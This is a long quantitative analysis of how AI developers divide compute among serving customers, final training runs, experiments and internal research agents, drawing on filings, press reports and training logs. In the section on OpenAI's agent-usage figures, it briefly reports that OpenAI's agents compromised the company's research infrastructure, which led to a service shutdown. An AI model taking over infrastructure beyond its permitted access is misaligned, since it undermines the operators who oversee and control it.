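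Zitron's numbers were more accurate than his forecast. Anthropic's revenue overtook all its compute spending in the first quarter of 2026, whereas he had argued, according to OSNews's summary, that the gap between its income and its cloud bills would widen as it succeeded. Projecting Epoch AI's budget forward would also have been misleading. The budget implies that inference cost 60 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025. At that rate, serving customers would have cost $9.8 billion in the first half of 2026, but it actually cost at most $3 billion, including free access.

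This is some reason to trust the leaked figures for OpenAI's past spending to within about ten percent, but much less reason to trust a split projected from them. The evidence covers only one company, though, and Anthropic's leaked figures were more consistent with each other than OpenAI's are.

### Ordering early and running short

Anthropic orders capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so the chips it used in the second quarter of 2026 were mostly the result of decisions made between late 2024 and mid-2025. Its revenue was then less than $0.8 billion a quarter, and later rose to $11.6 billion. Growth like that is very hard to plan for, and ordering too much or too little capacity is costly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that misjudging the growth rate by a year could bankrupt the company, according to Hindustan Times.

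A wrong forecast of customer demand can change the split as well as the total. If demand grows faster than planned, customers compete with researchers for a fixed number of chips. If it grows more slowly, the spare chips go to research because they have no other use, and development's share rises even though no one decided that research is worth more.

So far Anthropic has mostly had too few chips rather than too many, and customers want more than it can supply. The Indian Express' *Anthropic is racing to obtain the AI boom’s most vital resource* describes executives realising in late 2025 that they were running out of compute, and quotes Tom Brown, the company's chief compute officer, calling it "very clearly the bottleneck for all of our progress".

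Anthropic is therefore rationing scarce compute when it gives paying customers 27 percent, so that share is better evidence of what it values than the same share would be at a company with idle chips. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that Anthropic assigns its pooled capacity wherever it is most productive.

Anthropic may have given up a lot of sales. In the first half of 2026, it earned $6.80 of revenue for each dollar of cost of revenue, or about $5.50 after marketing and partners' fees. If another dollar spent on chips to serve customers would have earned a similar amount, Anthropic's managers must expect a great deal from the research that used the chips instead. But those figures are averages, and the additional dollar may have earned less. Subscriptions provided 21 percent of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscribers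 on a fixed monthly fee don't pay more when they are allowed more use. Some of the unmet demand probably came from these subscribers, and some from people who pay nothing.

Anthropic may also not weigh research against sales hour by hour. *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, Podcast Digest's summary of an interview with chief financial officer Krishna Rao, reports that the company will not let compute for model development fall below a minimum, even if customers suffer. The wording may not be Rao's. If the summary is right, the split will respond to the value of research only when development is above its minimum. At the minimum, research would keep the same number of chips even if serving customers became much more profitable.

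Short-term compute lets a company choose its total compute within the quarter, as well as how to split it. A company that pays well above the usual price for it must think the extra capacity is worth at least that much. The Tribune's *Anthropic revenue surges 1,127% to USD 17 billion in Q3* quotes Anthropic as expecting its use of short-term compute to keep growing in the near term. From the third quarter of 2026, its spending therefore reflects what it currently wants more closely, but is less useful for estimating how many chips it has.

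### What Anthropic has promised to buy

Tom's Hardware lists the main agreements in the October filing. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs.

| Supplier | Amount | Period | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (TPU leases) | About $161.2 billion | Five-year leases, some starting in 2026 | Only on default |
| TPU providers, including Google | $125 to $150 billion, estimated | Delivery from 2028 to 2031 | Not stated |
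| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, after initial periods ending in early 2027 |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Only if Google seriously breaches the contract |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Only if Amazon seriously breaches the contract |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to May 2033 | On a serious breach, or for capacity not delivered |
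| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Into 2033 | In limited cases, such as missed delivery |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | Into 2034 | Mostly if Lambda fails to secure its site in time |
| AMD | Expected to exceed $20 billion | First capacity in 2027 | Only if AMD seriously breaches the contract |

The October version left the total blank, so reporters added up minimums, maximums and estimates in different ways. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives one result in its title, while Tom's Hardware arrived at roughly $800 billion. The amendment gives the total as $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. About half is due before 2031, and most of the rest between then and 2045.

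Anthropic's minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases, rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. Leases that it had signed but not yet begun rose from about $50 billion to $321 billion over the same period. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic had already announced plans in November 2025 to invest $50 billion in American computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue was less than $9 billion.

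None of these contracts reserves capacity for research or for customers, so they can't be used to forecast the split, but they do set a minimum for total compute spending. Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, while its annualized third-quarter spending is $39.5 billion. Its compute bill must therefore grow by more than three-quarters even if it signs nothing else. The Indian Express, citing two people with knowledge of the plans, reports that Anthropic expects more than 3.5 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and aims to double that in 2027.

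If customers don't use their part of this capacity, development's share will rise by default. Anthropic could instead give up some capacity, and the SpaceXAI agreement would be the easiest large one to end. But it must pay the minimums owed to Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the chips.

### xAI, Google and Meta

SpaceX owns SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, which develops the Grok models. SpaceX's prospectus is informative mainly about chips that SpaceXAI doesn't use itself. According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), which draws on the prospectus, Anthropic rents capacity at SpaceXAI's Colossus data-centre complex for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029. The deal covers more than 220,000 graphics chips drawing more than 300 megawatts, and either side can end it on 90 days' notice. It has since grown, and by October Tom's Hardware put the cost at about $3.1 billion a month once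 SpaceXAI delivers the full capacity, which it expects to do in December.

No split of xAI's remaining compute between training and serving is publicly known. Its decision to rent a large block of chips to Anthropic, a competitor, suggests that it considers the rent worth more, for now, than what its own researchers or customers would have done with them, though the notice period lets it change its mind. The deal also shows that dividing compute between development and customer inference can miss some uses, because renting out chips is neither. A total of the industry's spending has to count these chips once, as Anthropic's, because Anthropic decides what runs on them.

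Google and Meta have no known public split either. Theirs are harder to estimate than Anthropic's because an AI laboratory is only one part of each company. Google's chips also run its search engine and cloud business, and Anthropic uses some of them. Meta's chips also select posts and advertisements. Company-wide spending on data centres is therefore a poor guide to how many chips the laboratory has, let alone how it uses them. An Epoch AI analysis arguing that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier models lacks a good estimate of the compute used by each of the five best-resourced laboratories.

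Much smaller companies have been more open. The Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai sold shares to the public in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. From these Epoch AI takes $142 million for MiniMax's development compute and $38 million for its inference in the first three quarters of 2025. For Z.ai the figures are $183 million and $9 million in the first half of that year. Set beside the two large American companies, they look like this:

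| Company and period | Development's share of compute | Revenue per dollar of compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai, first half of 2025 | 95% | $0.14 | Filed accounts |
| MiniMax, first three quarters of 2025 | 79% | $0.29 | Filed accounts |
| Anthropic, 2025 | 60% | $0.66 | Estimate from press reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | 49% | $0.77 | Estimate from press reports |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At least 66%, including all internal use | $1.82 | Bound from filed accounts |

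In the 2025 rows, companies with more revenue relative to compute put a smaller share of their compute into development. A company has to train a model before it can sell one, so a developer with few customers will spend nearly everything on development, and serving takes a larger share as customers arrive. On that pattern, Anthropic's development share should have kept falling in 2026, because it earned far more per dollar of compute than any of the others. It still put at least two-thirds of its compute into training, research and internal use.

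## Separating final training runs from experiments

AI companies publish even less about how they divide their development compute than about its total, but outsiders can estimate what it took to train the models they release. Epoch AI estimates the cost of the final training run for each model a company released, then subtracts the sum from the company's spending on development compute. The remainder went to everything else, probably mostly experiments.

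Companies pay for training months before they release the resulting model, so Epoch AI matched OpenAI's 2024 spending to the models that OpenAI released or announced about a quarter later, from April 2024 to March 2025. These include GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, a preview of o3 and the video model Sora Turbo.

### Two ways to price a training run

An analyst who knows roughly how many chips a run used, and for how long, can multiply:

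cost = chips × hours × price per chip-hour

For most models, outsiders have better evidence about the amount of computation. The cost is then:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Dividing a training run's total operations by the number a chip performs in an hour gives the chip-hours the run needs. The hourly number is the chip's peak operations per second, multiplied by its utilisation (the share of that peak it achieves) and by 3,600. Lower utilisation means more chip-hours and a higher bill.

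Epoch AI used the first formula for GPT-4.5 because it knew more about the cluster than about the computation. It estimated the number of chips partly from satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona, and the run probably lasted from May to September 2024. The low and high values below are 10th and 90th percentiles. Each midpoint is their geometric mean, the square root of low times high, which suits estimates that could be off by a multiple.

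| Input | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 chips | 40,000 | 100,000 | 63,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 | 122 |
| Price per chip-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 | $2.12 |

With all three inputs at their midpoints, the run took about 185 million chip-hours and cost about $390 million. With all three at their low values, it would have cost $130 million, and at their high values, $1.19 billion. But it's unlikely that all three are off in the same direction. If the errors are independent, there is roughly an 80 percent chance that the true cost is between $200 million and $750 million.

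The second formula gives a training cost of about $58 million for GPT-4o. Epoch AI estimates that the model's training used 1 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with a midpoint of about 2.2 × 10²⁵. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak, so at 23 percent utilisation, training would have taken about 27 million chip-hours, at $2.12 each. The 23 percent is the midpoint of Denain and Wu's assumed range for Chinese companies' H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. OpenAI probably achieved higher utilisation, so the cost estimate may be a little high.

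The other OpenAI models in the window add about $45 million when priced the same way, more than half of it for Sora Turbo. This brings the total to around $490 million, four-fifths of it for GPT-4.5. Epoch AI's own total is about $500 million, or 9.6 percent of the $5 billion it estimates OpenAI spent on development compute that year.

Final runs took a minority of the money under a range of assumptions about GPT-4.5's cost and the amortisation period behind the $5 billion total. Even if GPT-4.5's final run cost $1.19 billion, final runs would have taken only about a quarter of the $5 billion. With the original estimate for GPT-4.5, changing the total to $4 billion or $7 billion would move the share to 12 or 7 percent.

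Few developers publish both the chip-hours and the bill for a run, so these formulas are hard to test. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) tests them on BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters that an international group of researchers trained on a French public supercomputer. The final run took 1.16 million hours on Nvidia A100 chips, which the study estimates would cost $1.99 million at cloud rates. The grant for the entire project was about €3 million, and the final run used 37 percent of the project's energy, which implies that the run cost about $1.2 million. Because the chip-hours are known, nearly all of the gap between the two estimates comes from the price per chip-hour. A public supercomputer is an extreme case, but OpenAI didn't pay Microsoft ordinary market rates either. If it paid less than $2 an hour, its final runs took an even smaller share of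 its spending.

### MiniMax and Z.ai

An estimate for one company in one year could be a fluke. Denain and Wu were able to study two more companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, because both published their accounts when they sold shares. Both also publish most of their models, which makes their final training runs easier to estimate.

Denain and Wu compare the final training runs of the models MiniMax released in 2025 with the company's $141 million of development compute from October 2024 to September 2025. The final runs come to 22.6 percent of that total. For Z.ai, they compare the final runs of models released from October 2024 to September 2025 with $216 million of development compute from July 2024 to June 2025, and get 12.3 percent.

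These percentages are rough. Denain and Wu simulate 50,000 combinations of price (again $1.50 to $3), utilisation (15 to 35 percent in pretraining) and, for some models, FLOP. Each combination applies the same price and utilisation to every model, because both depend largely on market conditions. An error in either therefore shifts the estimates for all of a company's models in the same direction and doesn't average out. Even if every FLOP count were exact, these two inputs would leave an 80 percent range of about 7 to 21 percent for Z.ai and 13 to 39 percent for MiniMax.

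The spending totals for the two Chinese companies may be too low, which would make their shares for final runs look too high. MiniMax's $141 million is supposed to cover four quarters, yet it is slightly less than the $142 million that Epoch AI gives for the last three alone. If the $141 million leaves out the last quarter of 2024, MiniMax's share for final runs should be lower than 22.6 percent. Z.ai's total covers only what it paid outside suppliers. The company also owns and leases some equipment, and if it used much of that equipment for research, its share would be lower too.

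The faster a company's spending grows, the more a mismatch between the dates of its spending and its model releases can distort its share. Z.ai spent $183 million of its $216 million in the second half of the period. If it paid for a final run in June 2025 and released the model that October, the spending total would include the run's cost, but the model would fall outside the window. The subtraction would then count the final run as an experiment.

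MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. Denain and Wu estimate that its final run cost $18 million, with a 90 percent range of $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, final runs' share of MiniMax's spending falls from 22.6 to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent range of 6.4 to 23.5 percent. Adding Hailuo 02 back at the low end of its cost range raises the share to about 16 percent, and adding it at the high end raises it to about 48 percent.

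The 12.2 percent figure is too low for MiniMax's other models because it leaves out Hailuo's final runs but counts the experiments that led to them. Hailuo brought in about a third of MiniMax's revenue in 2025. If it also took a third of development compute, the other models' final runs would make up 18 percent of the rest.

The largest unresolved technical question is how efficiently chips run during reinforcement learning. Denain and Wu assume utilisation of 5 to 20 percent in their main text but 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, and it is unclear which range produced the published shares. The geometric midpoints are 10 and about 3 percent, so the same reinforcement learning costs about three times as much under the appendix's assumption. If reinforcement learning makes up a tenth of a model's operations, that raises the estimated cost of the whole run by about 44 percent. Z.ai's share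 would then be 17.7 percent if the simulation used the main text's range and the appendix is right, or 8.6 percent in the reverse case. Final runs are a minority either way, but the uncertainty is larger than the gap between Z.ai and OpenAI.

### What the remainder contains

Subtracting the cost of final runs from OpenAI's $5 billion leaves about $4.5 billion, not all of which went to experiments.

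If the inputs are right, the remainder is an upper limit on experiment compute, because it includes other spending too. Some of it paid for synthetic data. Some went to models that OpenAI never released, and only some of those were experiments. A company might, for example, train a large model to teach smaller ones and keep it in-house. The remainder also includes the final runs of models that a company sold directly to particular customers without a public release, because Denain and Wu leave those models out, though they doubt this changes much. It also includes what the company paid for idle chips and any internal inference that it books as research.

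Olmo 3 gives a rough idea of how far below the ceiling spending on experiments might be. The chip-hours for generating its data can't be compared with the rest, but the estimates of energy use can. Those in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* come to about 1.9 gigawatt-hours for the final runs, 2.0 for data generation and 8.3 for experiments, including failed runs. By these estimates, about a fifth of the energy outside the final runs went to generating data. If OpenAI's remainder had the same mix, experiments would have cost at most $3.6 billion. OpenAI is a very different organisation, so this figure illustrates the size of the correction and isn't an estimate.

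Most of these shares are shares of money, and the split looks different when measured in operations. Suppose final runs take 10 percent of the money and run at 30 percent utilisation, while everything else runs at 15 percent. Final runs then get twice as many operations from each dollar and perform 18 percent of the total. More generally, if final runs take a share *s* of spending and achieve *r* times the utilisation of other work, their share of the operations is:

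*rs* ÷ (*rs* + 1 − *s*)

OpenAI's final runs would have performed half of its operations only if their utilisation had been more than nine times that of its other work. That seems very unlikely, though a factor of two or three is plausible, and three would bring their share of operations to about 24 percent. The dollar share better reflects what the company gave up to run its experiments, while the share of operations matters more for forecasting how much computation a new model needs.

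In Olmo 3's records, the gap in efficiency looks small. Work before the final runs took 82.2 percent of GPU-hours and 80.9 percent of GPU energy, so a chip used in an experiment drew only about 8 percent less power than one in a final run. But power is a rough measure of useful computation, and a log of individual runs leaves out time when chips sit idle between runs. *LLaMA* (2023), a paper on Meta's first LLaMA models, uses a cruder method that may include idle time. It estimates that developing the models occupied 2,048 A100 chips for about five months, or 7.5 million chip-hours if they ran day and night.

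Final runs can leave chips idle too. During reinforcement learning for Olmo 3, one group of chips generated attempts at problems while another updated the model. Generating a batch took about eight times as long as learning from it, so the chips that updated the model were idle about 75 percent of the time, even though the team had put a lot of engineering into avoiding this. As reinforcement learning becomes a bigger part of final runs, their advantage over experiments in utilisation could shrink.

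### Developers that logged their runs

Logs from open developers give a direct check on the subtraction method, since nobody has to infer a run's cost from a model's size or a guess about rental prices. The logged shares vary far more than the three estimates for companies:

| Developer or project | Final runs' share | Measured in | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moshi | Under 4% | GPU-hours | Logs |
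| OpenAI, 2024 | 9.6% | Dollars | Subtraction |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | 12.3% | Dollars | Subtraction |
| Olmo 3 | 17.8% | GPU-hours, without data generation | Logs |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | 22.6% | Dollars | Subtraction |
| BLOOM | 37% | Emissions | Project records |
| Earlier OLMo models | 66% | Energy | Logs |

Earlier work at the Allen Institute for AI, the developer of Olmo 3, is the outlier. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) measured 913 megawatt-hours for full training runs and 459 for the 813 runs that came before them. Preparation used about half as much energy as final training, or about a third of the total. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* misstates this result as about 50 percent of total compute, and so understates how much the balance has changed since.

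Two adjustments bring the earlier models somewhat closer to the rest. Morrison and colleagues' list of final runs includes six unreleased models that the institute trained for internal experiments. Counting those as experiments lowers the final runs' share of energy from 66 to 60 percent. Preparation took 680,000 of the earlier models' 1.65 million GPU-hours, or 41 percent, which is a fairer comparison with Olmo 3's 82 percent. Preparation's share of GPU-hours therefore doubled from one generation to the next.

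*The Hidden Cost of Thinking* attributes the increase to the longer sequence of training stages. Olmo 3 has at least six, and the team had to find good settings and data for each. Preparation took over 91 percent of the compute in every post-training stage, and 97.5 percent in the stage between pretraining and post-training, where the team tried out data mixtures. But extra stages can't be the whole explanation, because preparation took 68.5 percent of the compute in Olmo 3's pretraining alone, compared with 41 percent across all the work on the earlier models. The team may also have become more ambitious or kept better records.

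The BLOOM project's own paper, *BLOOM* (2022), attributes 37 percent of emissions to the final run and the rest to intermediate runs, evaluation and similar work. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* puts the final run's share of BLOOM's compute at 31 percent, but notes that this counts only work on the cluster that trained the final model. Including experiments run elsewhere would lower the share further.

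Moshi, a speech model that the laboratory Kyutai built from scratch over nine months, is at the other extreme. Kyutai shared the logs of 3,534 runs. Design work and the search for good settings took 71 percent of the compute, failed runs 10 percent and debugging about 4 percent. Another 11 percent went to ablations and safety tests, mostly after the final model was finished. Kyutai ran many of those ablations to support claims in a paper, and a company that publishes less might skip them. The study leaves out extra machines that Kyutai rented for three months, so the final runs' true share may be even smaller.

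Kyutai was a new organisation with no previous projects, so its logs include research that an older laboratory might have counted under an earlier model. The scope of the count probably affects OpenAI's figure too. Its 9.6 percent is a share of everything the company spent on development compute, including research that led to no product, while Olmo 3's 17.8 percent covers a single project. This difference in scope may explain part of the gap.

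The logs support the finding that modern development uses more compute outside final runs than in them, but they don't show that the share used by final runs is fixed at 10 or 20 percent. The Allen Institute's earlier models show that a competent developer with a simple process can put most of its compute into final runs. Those models had at most 13 billion parameters and went through less post-training than today's commercial models, which may matter.

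The logs also show that most experiments are small, but the large ones use most of the compute. In the Moshi project, 13 percent of the runs used 89 percent of the compute, excluding the text model at its core, and 19 runs used 30 percent. Forty-two percent of the runs failed, but Kyutai stopped most of those quickly. At the Allen Institute, the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models, the largest in the earlier family, accounted for about 70 percent of the compute used for preparation.

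### Do followers need fewer experiments?

If most development spending goes on finding out what works, a company that can learn from the leaders should be able to avoid much of that spending. It can read their papers, hire people who have heard what worked, or train on the output of their models (distillation). Sometimes just knowing that something is possible is enough. Denain and Wu therefore expect followers to put a larger share of their development compute into final runs than frontier companies do.

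MiniMax seems to fit this pattern better than Z.ai, another follower. For each dollar spent on final runs, MiniMax spent about $3.40 on other development compute, compared with $7.10 at Z.ai and $9.40 at OpenAI. Given the errors involved, Z.ai's figure isn't far from OpenAI's. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 13 million exchanges.

MiniMax fits less well on a closer look, because its high share comes mainly from Hailuo 02, a video generation model that conversations with Claude would have done little to help build. Without Hailuo, MiniMax's ratio is about the same as Z.ai's, or somewhat lower if the experiments behind Hailuo are also excluded. The evidence seems inconclusive, as Denain and Wu say.

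The ratio may also be the wrong test. If a follower spent less on experiments but also trained a smaller final model, the ratio could stay the same even though copying had saved it a lot of money. MiniMax's remainder was about $110 million, around one-fortieth of OpenAI's. That could be because copying is cheap or because MiniMax was building less capable models. Telling which would require comparing what different companies spent to reach the same level of capability.

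Moshi allows a cleaner comparison within a single project. To produce training conversations, Kyutai built a second speech model, a variant of the main one with slightly different post-training, and by then it knew what worked. Final runs took 10.6 percent of the second model's post-training compute, compared with 0.9 percent for the main model, and 8.2 percent of its fine-tuning compute, compared with 2 percent. The final runs took a larger share the second time, as the argument about followers predicts, but Kyutai had full access to its own code, data and failed attempts, and a rival would have much less information.

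Kyutai was closer to being a real follower when it built the text model inside Moshi, because the recipe for such models was by then well established and much of it public. Final training took 15.5 percent of that model's compute, about four times the share for the project as a whole. Kyutai still used more than five times as much compute preparing the model as it did on the final run.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* draws a similar conclusion from the Chinese companies. MiniMax and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu) still spend far more on experiments than on final runs, so learning from others has not removed their need to experiment. The companies with the most compute also take ideas from others by reading academic papers, studying open models and hiring researchers from smaller rivals, so OpenAI can copy MiniMax too.

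Followers would need some experiments even if every good idea were public, because a recipe that works on one company's data and chips has to be adjusted for another's. This matters for the takeoff dispute because, if much experiment compute goes into making known ideas work, automated researchers would save little of it just by having better ideas. To save much, they would also have to get the adjustments right in fewer or smaller runs.

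## Separating the running of AI researchers from the experiments they run

Outside final training runs, AI companies use part of their development compute to run agents and much of the rest for experiments, which agents increasingly launch themselves. No company publishes the split, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released figures on how heavily their staff use agents. With some assumptions, these figures give a rough estimate of the share used to run agents.

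Anthropic probably has better numbers than it has released. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post proposing statistics that AI companies should report. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* gives two of these statistics for a week in July. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute for AI research and development, and about 12 percent of the part used for AI-driven research. Anthropic needed estimates of both totals to calculate these percentages.

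Anthropic published neither total, but the percentages imply an upper limit. If AI-driven research had used more than half of Anthropic's research compute that week, 12 percent of the AI-driven compute would have exceeded 6 percent of all research compute. So AI-driven research used at most about half. Its true share may have been far lower, and "AI-driven" may include the experiments that agents launched as well as the agents themselves.

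### What OpenAI's figures count

The main source for OpenAI is its own post, *Research acceleration* (2026). By mid-August, the median researcher there was using more than $600 of inference a day, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000, valued at the API prices that outside developers pay. The computing costs OpenAI less than that, although Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls these figures computing costs.

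"Researcher" here means anyone in OpenAI's research organisation, including people who manage projects or build infrastructure. The dollar figures cover most, but not all, of the agent use in research. They leave out the rest of the company, where agent use has also grown quickly. *How agents are transforming work* measures this growth in output tokens, the word fragments a model writes. Between November 2025 and June 2026, median use among active users rose 56-fold in research, 27-fold in engineering and 13-fold in the legal department.

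OpenAI's agents also logged 3.1 workdays for every human workday in the research organisation. That is 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. Agents can run side by side and through the night, and Tunguz, an investor, suggests that the ratio may amount to a machine working 24 hours while a person works eight. OpenAI measured how long the agents ran, and an agent can run for hours without achieving anything, so the ratio does not establish what Kahn describes as more than three days of research output per human day. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed someone to step in at least once.

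Most of the growth is recent. Willison (2026), a software blogger, reads OpenAI's chart as showing a median near zero through February, about $50 a day in April and $150 in June, then a steep climb from late July to roughly $600. His best guess is that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If OpenAI valued Astra's tokens at a higher price than older models' tokens, some of the jump reflects price rather than heavier use. On 20 July, OpenAI also temporarily shut down a service used for training after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Researchers had to rebuild their workflows under new restrictions and may have used agents heavily to do so, which could have raised the mid-August figure.

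### What Anthropic's figures count

About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. If that is an average over the whole month, the agents ran for a total of about 22 million hours. Anthropic also says it screened more than a billion agent decisions in August. If both counts cover the same agents, each agent made a decision about every 80 seconds on average. That is slow for software, so many of the agents were probably waiting for code or an experiment to finish.

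Anthropic's amended prospectus covers more of the company. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the list-price value of the company's internal Claude use first exceeded its monthly personnel expenses in April 2026. That value grew more than 250-fold between January and September. The personnel expenses exclude stock awards, which can be a large part of pay at AI companies, so they are well below the full cost of the staff.

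This value includes use by sales and operations teams as well as by researchers and engineers. It probably also includes Claude's work generating and processing training data, which counts as data generation, not running AI researchers. An estimate of the compute used to run AI researchers has to exclude the sales and operations use and the data work.

Anthropic also reports that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development work, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Mint says Anthropic based this measure on internal work records, including Slack messages. It measures the share of work, not the share of compute, which could be 2 percent or 40 percent for the same work.

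### Converting list price to cost

The share of development compute that runs AI researchers is:

share = list-price value × (cost ÷ list price) ÷ development compute

A company's spending on serving its customers is the best public guide to the middle term. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, Anthropic's cost of revenue was about 15 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If internal use costs as much to run as customer use, each dollar of internal Claude use, valued at list price, costs Anthropic about 15 cents.

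The true ratio could be lower because cost of revenue may include more than compute, and because subscribers and large customers often pay less than list price, so the cost is a smaller fraction of list price than of revenue. It could be higher because researchers may use unreleased models that cost more to run. The expensive short-term compute Anthropic bought in the third quarter would also raise it. If all of that capacity had served customers, cost of revenue would have been about 30 percent of revenue or more. A range of 10 to 30 percent seems reasonable for Anthropic.

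OpenAI's ratio is probably higher. Serving its paying users cost about 34 cents per dollar of revenue in 2025, and the ratio may have fallen since, as Anthropic's did. A range of 15 to 50 percent allows for a large improvement or none.

Anthropic could have sold the compute that its agents use, which is a reason to value it at list price, but the same reason applies to the compute that its experiments use. Valuing both at what customers would have paid gives the same split as valuing both at cost. Valuing agents at list price and experiments at cost makes the agents' share look several times too large.

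### An estimate for OpenAI

OpenAI published a median and a 90th percentile, but the total depends on the mean, which a few heavy users can pull far above the median. A common way to model such lopsided data is a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of use follows a bell curve. On a bell curve the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation *d* and the mean are:

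*d* = ln(7,000 ÷ 600) ÷ 1.28 ≈ 1.92

mean = 600 × e^(*d*² ÷ 2) ≈ $3,800 a day

The mean of $3,800 a day is more than six times the median. It implies that the top 1 percent of researchers each use about $130,000 a day, which seems too much, so $3,800 is better treated as a high estimate. If nobody used more than $7,000 a day, the same curve would give a mean of about $1,700. The geometric midpoint of the two means is $2,500, or about $100 per hour that an agent runs.

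OpenAI doesn't publish the size of its research organisation, so the headcount below is a guess. The number of days is uncertain because OpenAI doesn't say whether its daily figures include weekends. The estimate of development compute is based on the $32 billion OpenAI planned to spend on training in 2026.

| Input | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in the research organisation | 1,000 | 3,000 | 1,700 |
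| Mean use per person per day, at list price | $1,700 | $3,800 | $2,500 |
| Days of use per year | 250 | 365 | 300 |
| Cost as a share of list price | 15% | 50% | 27% |
| Development compute per year | $25 billion | $40 billion | $32 billion |

At the midpoints of the input ranges, the research organisation was using agents at a rate of about $1.3 billion a year at list price. That cost OpenAI about $340 million, or 1.1 percent of its development compute. If the errors in the inputs are independent and each range has about an 80 percent chance of containing the true value, the 80 percent range for the share is 0.4 to 3 percent. The ratio of cost to list price contributes most to this uncertainty, followed by headcount. Even with every input at the extreme that most increases the share, the share would be only about 8 percent.

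Without the conversion to cost, the share would be 4 percent instead of 1.1. The estimate excludes agents missing from the research organisation's figures, but they would have to use several times as much as the ones OpenAI counted to bring the share to even 5 percent.

The result also fits OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Median use in early July was about a quarter of its mid-August level. If the share moved with the median, it was about 0.3 percent in early July and close to zero six months earlier, and a 100-fold increase is easy to achieve from such a small base.

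### An estimate for Anthropic

Anthropic doesn't publish internal use per employee, but its comparison of internal use with personnel costs gives a starting point for an estimate. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* puts headcount at about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, up about 170 percent in a year. If hiring was steady, Anthropic had roughly 3,400 employees in April. Assuming salary and benefits of $25,000 to $50,000 a month each, they cost $85 million to $170 million a month before stock awards. Internal use exceeded personnel costs for the first time in April. If it was roughly doubling each month, it was between one and two times personnel costs that month.

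The next step is to estimate how much use grew from April to September, which the disclosed figures leave very uncertain. Growth of 250-fold over eight months is almost exactly a doubling every month. At that steady rate, use would have grown eightfold by April and another 31-fold by September. But if most of the growth came early, when staff first took up agents in large numbers, use would have grown much less after April. For example, if it had already grown 50-fold by April, it would have grown only fivefold after that.

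Anthropic spent an average of $3.3 billion a month on compute in the third quarter. Spending was rising, so September's bill was probably about $3.9 billion. Development took perhaps 50 to 75 percent of that, depending on how much went to serving customers.

| Input | Low | High | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel costs in April, without stock awards | $85 million | $170 million | $120 million |
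| Internal use in April as a multiple of personnel costs | 1 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Growth in internal use from April to September | 5-fold | 31-fold | 12.5-fold |
| Part of internal use that runs AI researchers | 50% | 90% | 67% |
| Cost as a share of list price | 10% | 30% | 17% |
| Development compute in September | $2.0 billion | $2.9 billion | $2.4 billion |

The midpoints give internal use worth $2.1 billion at list price in September. Two-thirds of that, at 17 percent of list price, comes to about $240 million, or 10 percent of development compute. The 80 percent range is about 3 to 34 percent. The path of growth contributes more than half of the uncertainty, well ahead of the ratio of cost to list price. The next table varies the path and keeps everything else at its midpoint:

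| Growth, January to April | Growth, April to September | List-price value in September | Value per agent-hour in August | Share of development compute in September |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 5-fold | $0.9 billion | $28 | 4% |
| 20-fold | 12.5-fold | $2.1 billion | $57 | 10% |
| 8-fold | 31-fold | $5.4 billion | $120 | 25% |
| 4-fold | 62-fold | $10.6 billion | $208 | 50% |

Two checks suggest that the last path is wrong. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month in the third quarter, so on that path its 5,300 employees would have used nearly twice as much Claude, by value, as all its customers paid for. That is hard to believe of a company that was short of chips and turning away demand. If internal use had doubled steadily instead, it would have been worth about as much as customers paid, which is surprising but possible.

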